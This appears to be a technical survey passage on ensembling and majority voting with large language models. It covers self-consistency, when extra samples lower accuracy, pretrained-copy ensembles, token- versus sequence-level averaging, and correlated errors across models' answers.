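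Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, report that LoRA ensembles consistently improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) applied the method to Mistral-7B and added a penalty that treats the pretrained model as a Bayesian prior. The penalty keeps every member of the ensemble close to the pretrained model, so it may also limit their diversity.

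Averaging may not be the main reason for the better calibration. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found that a single network with a LoRA correction was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 separate networks in most of its experiments. The paper suggests that training so few parameters may itself favour good calibration, and it found that raising the rank too far could make calibration worse. Adding members mainly improved accuracy. A fair test of a LoRA ensemble's calibration should therefore compare it with both a single LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one.

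## Ensembles and votes of language models, from 2022

Even a LoRA ensemble requires some training for each member. Asking a finished language model the same question again requires none, because the program usually picks each word partly at random and so may reach a different answer. Ensembles of language models now get their votes from four sources:

- Repeated samples come from one model with one prompt and differ only in the random choices along the way.
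- Reworded prompts also go to a single model, much like the altered copies of an image in test-time augmentation.
- Separately trained copies share a design and a training text but start from different random weights.
- Different companies' models differ in design, size and training data, though much of that data may be the same public text.

### Voting over repeated samples

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the simplest version:

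1. Put a few worked examples before the question, so that the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.
2. Sample many solutions. The main experiments used 40.
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The lower figure is for a single solution generated by always choosing the most probable next word. One problem asks how far apart a cyclist's two stops are on a 60-mile trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. The single solution left out the last 15 miles and gave 40, while two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25 with different reasoning. Voting helps if correct solutions tend to agree and mistakes lead to many different answers.

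Voting improves accuracy less in newer models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder maths problems. Four models that reason at length before answering were right 94.8% to 96.4% of the time with one sample, and a vote over eight samples added 1.1 percentage points. The four that answered without this reasoning were right 84.4% to 90.2% of the time with one sample, and voting added 3.5 points. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors.

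Reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi ran Qwen3, whose long reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. For the 8-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five data sets. A vote can't easily correct shared errors, but reasoning also left far fewer problems on which most samples were wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

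Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to more confident samples. Across 280 combinations of method, model and data set, none was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

### More samples can lower accuracy

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) use this in *When More Sampling Hurts* to prove that the vote converges on the model's most frequent answer. A vote over many samples is therefore right only where that answer is correct, or in Breiman's terms, where the model is order-correct.

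Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. Each sample is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a majority vote.

| Samples | Easier half | Harder half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 21.6 | 55.6 |
| 11 | 98.8 | 7.8 | 53.3 |
| 101 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Three samples help slightly, but a large vote is worse than a single sample because Condorcet's condition fails on the harder half.

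With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples per MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, and the accuracy of the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The right answer had an outright majority on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, it won without a majority because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

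At least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems, but a vote cannot select a correct answer that is rare. That takes a separate check, such as running code against tests. Bay and Yearick found that samples for the same problem were already almost independent, so making them more independent would not improve the vote. The vote is limited by the probabilities that all the samples share.

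Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A vote of 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. This can happen if a model is right 20% of the time on two questions and 50% on a third. A large vote changes these rates to 0%, 0% and 100%, so the average rises from 30% to 33% even though accuracy falls on two of the three questions.

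Wang and colleagues had found that agreement among samples closely tracked accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it as a measure of confidence. Agreement was a poor measure of confidence on GPQA Diamond. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna also tried voting only when a few initial samples disagreed, which used fewer samples but did not improve accuracy.

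### Separately pretrained copies

Copies of a language model pretrained from different random starts can differ in their most frequent answers, so averaging them can correct mistakes that repeated sampling from one copy cannot. However, pretraining several copies takes a lot of computing power. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked whether it might be worthwhile once developers have more computing power than new text to train on.

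Kim and colleagues limited training to 200 million tokens of web text, which each model read many times. With ordinary settings, larger models eventually overfitted. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength, loss kept falling as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to these results and extended it to an infinitely large model. They did the same for ensembles with more and more members, averaging the members' logits.

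| What grows without limit | Projected loss |
|---|---|
| Size of a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| Number of such models, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Both number and size | 3.17 |

Lowering the loss by 0.09 raises the geometric mean probability of the actual next token by about 9%. The retuned members were trained on more passes over the text with weaker weight decay, so each overfitted more, but averaging removed some of the resulting error. Fredsgaard and Schmidt describe this difference between the best settings for one network and for an ensemble.

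The limits are extrapolations, but the actual loss of an ensemble of only three 300-million-parameter models was below 3.43, the projected limit for a single model. Members can also be too small, since even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models was projected to do worse than that limit. Kim and colleagues suggest that the multi-view theory explains the ensemble's advantage.

An ensemble can be distilled into a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Eight models together had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of the same size. A student model with 300 million parameters, trained on the original text and on text generated by the ensemble, reached 3.36. It kept 83% of the gain with an eighth of the ensemble's parameters.

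Ensembling also helped when the models shared their pretraining. Kim and colleagues continued training eight copies of Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A single model averaged 35.8% on three maths benchmarks, and the ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%.

A second study supports the advantage over larger models. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, November 2026), four models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, with the same training computation. Yang and colleagues also analysed a simplified model with squared error, in which the expected loss of E members trained on the same data is

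shared error + (one member's error − shared error)/E

This has the same form as the variance formula for correlated members, except that the shared error (the expected product of two members' errors on the same input) also includes bias. In their experiments, averaging also reduced overfitting late in training, so an ensemble could benefit from more passes through the text than a single model could.

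Both studies used far less text than large commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens. Yang and colleagues used 10 to 100 million tokens, and Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion in their pretraining runs. Kim and colleagues' projections imply that the advantage persists with more text, but nobody has shown this at commercial scale. The comparisons also assume that text is scarce. A developer with plenty of unused text might do better to train one larger model on it.

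### Averaging text is not like averaging classes

An ensemble of image classifiers averages their class probabilities and returns the most probable class. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program running the model usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and two models give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, which average to 0.6. A program that returns the answer with the highest average probability is always right on this question. A program that samples from the averaged probabilities is right only 60% of the time, the same as the average accuracy of the two models when each is sampled alone.

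Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, explain why. Choosing one of the two models by a coin toss and sampling from it gives "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, which is again 0.6. In general, if member i has weight λᵢ and gives token y a probability of pᵢ(y), both procedures produce y with probability

Σᵢ λᵢ·pᵢ(y)

A program can therefore run one randomly chosen model for each token instead of all of them. In the reported tests, this was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running the full ensemble, and the results were closely matched. For the same reason, a one-token answer sampled from the averaged ensemble is no more likely to be correct than one sampled from a randomly chosen member. To gain accuracy, the program has to return the ensemble's most probable answer or take a vote over several samples.

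For longer answers, averaging token by token differs from averaging over whole texts. Suppose we ask two models to name a city. Model A always answers "New York". Model B always answers "Los Angeles", but if the text already begins with "New", it continues with "Orleans". Averaging over whole texts gives New York and Los Angeles a probability of 50% each, which is the same as picking one model at random and letting it write the entire answer. Averaging token by token gives "New" a probability of 50% and, after "New", gives "York" and "Orleans" 50% each. The ensemble therefore answers "New Orleans" a quarter of the time, which neither model would do alone.

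Ensembles can multiply probabilities instead of adding them, which favours text that is reasonably likely under every member. Averaging logits, as in the pretraining experiments, does this for each token. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, illustrate the choice between multiplying the probabilities of single tokens and those of whole texts. They give GPT-2, an early language model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the probabilities should favour people who are both physicists and authors.

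Multiplying probabilities token by token put too much probability on endings like "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole endings favoured "Carl Sagan" much more. As a check, the same endings were scored after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-ending products and only 0.09 with the token-by-token products.

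Exact calculation over whole texts is impossible because there are infinitely many of them. Chan and colleagues approximate it by generating many texts in parallel. They weight each unfinished text to correct for the difference between the ensemble's probabilities and those used to choose the tokens, and from time to time they replace low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. In their tests, which combined different prompts as well as different models, products consistently beat averages, and more accurate approximations sometimes improved the results further.

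### Shared mistakes across companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies provide independent votes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for company and design. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two good models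 that give the true answer to a mislabelled question count as making the same mistake.

An ensemble can still be right when two members make the same mistake if a third is correct, so the rate at which all members fail together also matters. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 MATH-500 questions that every model had attempted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%, and some of the 17 may reflect faulty answer keys or grading. Any method that returns one of the models' answers, such as voting or choosing a model for each question, can be right on at most 94.8% of these questions, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

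Correlations between pairs of models cannot reveal this rate. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions, and compare two cases:

| Question | Models wrong in case 1 | Models wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on half of the questions and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in case 1 and on none in case 2, and a majority vote is 75% accurate in case 1 and 25% accurate in case 2. The pairwise figures therefore don't determine how often all three models fail together or how accurate a majority vote is.

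Estimating the joint failure rate from pairs therefore requires assuming how larger groups fail. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations among all 67 language models. It predicted that they would all fail on 2.3% of the questions, less than half the actual rate. Apparently, all the models fail on some questions for a common reason, and pairwise figures understate its effect.

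The format of the questions also affects how often models appear to fail together. Chen gave a set of models the same 79 GPQA Diamond questions with and without answer options. For each question, at least one model was right when given options, but all the models were wrong on ten of the questions without them. When dozens of models choose among four options, one of them will often be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it is.

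### Reworded questions or different models

Changing the prompt can add diversity without a second model, but plain sampling worked better in early tests. On GSM8K, Google's LaMDA-137B was right 17.1% of the time with a single answer. Wang and colleagues raised this to 19.2% by putting the worked examples in the prompt in 40 different orders and voting over the most probable answer for each. Voting over three different sets of examples gave 18.6%, while voting over 40 sampled solutions with one prompt gave 27.7%. Reordering the examples probably changed the reasoning less than sampling did.

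Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, compared rewording the question with mixing models. GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of each yes-or-no question, and the three votes came either from one model answering all three interpretations or from three models answering the same one. Rosales and Miret conclude that rewording works better, because the combined answer did better relative to the best of its three members. For Llama models, the vote over interpretations was on average 11.1 points above its best member, and the vote over models was 10.5 points below.

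The Llama results are weak evidence, however. Llama 2 scored below 10% on the reworded questions from two of the three data sets, far worse than a coin toss, probably because the program could not find a clear yes or no in many replies. The GPT results, in per cent, are more informative when compared with GPT-4's answer to the original question:

| Data set | GPT-4, original question | GPT-4, vote over three interpretations | Vote of three GPT models |
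|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.4 | 77.9 | 77.3 |
| StrategyQA | 74.9 | 69.7 | 68.0 |
| PubMedQA | 68.5 | 81.8 | 92.8 |

On two of the three data sets, asking GPT-4 the original question once beat either vote. On the third, which has questions about medical research, mixing models did best. All of these models are old by 2026 standards.

Mixing models of unequal quality often lowers accuracy, because the weaker ones can outvote the best. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models and found that on hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member. When the models had similar accuracy, however, three votes from different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between samples of the same one. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were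 more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, reached a similar conclusion for models that answer questions about images. They tested 24 ensembles on 20 data sets, returning the answer with the highest confidence instead of taking a vote. Many mixtures beat their best member, but some did worse, depending on the data set, the prompt and how confidence was measured. Smith and Ferrie recommend starting with several runs of one strong model. Such runs have comparable confidence scores, whereas two companies' models may give scores of 90% and 70% to answers that are equally likely to be right.
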